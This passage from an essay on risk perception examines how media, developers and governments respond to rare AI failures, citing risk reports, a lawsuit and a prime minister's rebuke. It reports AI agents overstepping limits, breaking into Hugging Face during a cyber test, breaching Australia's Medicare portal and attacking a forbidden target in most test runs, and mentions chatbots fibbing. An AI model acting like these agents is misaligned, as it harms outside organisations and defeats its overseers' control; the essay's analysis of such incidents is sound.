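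Journalists can also choose which numbers to emphasize. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and most of the coverage led with that change. The Next Web instead put a count in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That count includes all the chats without the filters, not just those in which someone asked for dangerous help. Readers who take it as a measure of harm are confusing the number of exposures with the number of harmful events.

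### After the break-in

Developers and officials do act on some unlikely failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then imposed strict controls on training and testing. Soon afterwards it concluded that the model Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. In response, it encrypted copies of the model, set up monitoring that can page a person to stop a job, required models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and paused work that didn't comply.

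OpenAI also designed a new test based on what had happened, in which it gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target they were not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs. Astra never did.

Anthropic said it had raised its own risk rating because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

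Such an event can draw official condemnation even when it does little harm. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

This is roughly what we'd expect if people react strongly to vivid risks, however rare. People didn't need to know what share of agents break into other organisations' computers to be alarmed that some had.

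But the reactions could also have been reasonable. Before July, an overseer might have thought that agents would not break out of a test and attack another company, and one case refuted that. By contrast, an overseer learns almost nothing new from the thousandth fib about a web page. In Australia, some of the anger may have been because the government didn't learn of the June breach until September. OpenAI's response is also hard to interpret because the company was reacting to Astra's growing abilities as well as to the break-in.

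To show that officials were neglecting probability, we would need to see them respond just as strongly to evidence that such break-ins were a hundred times rarer than they had thought. No government has had to decide publicly how to respond to such evidence. The incidents do show that regulators don't always dismiss rare AI failures, since a few events were enough to bring a lawsuit and a prime minister's rebuke.

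Institutions also handle single events more easily than rates, whatever their staff believe. A break-in has a date, a victim and a log that investigators can examine. When a chatbot costs 100,000 people 10 cents each, nobody has a loss worth suing over, and most don't know they lost anything. Somebody has to add up the losses and act for everyone affected, as the FTC's footnote allows.
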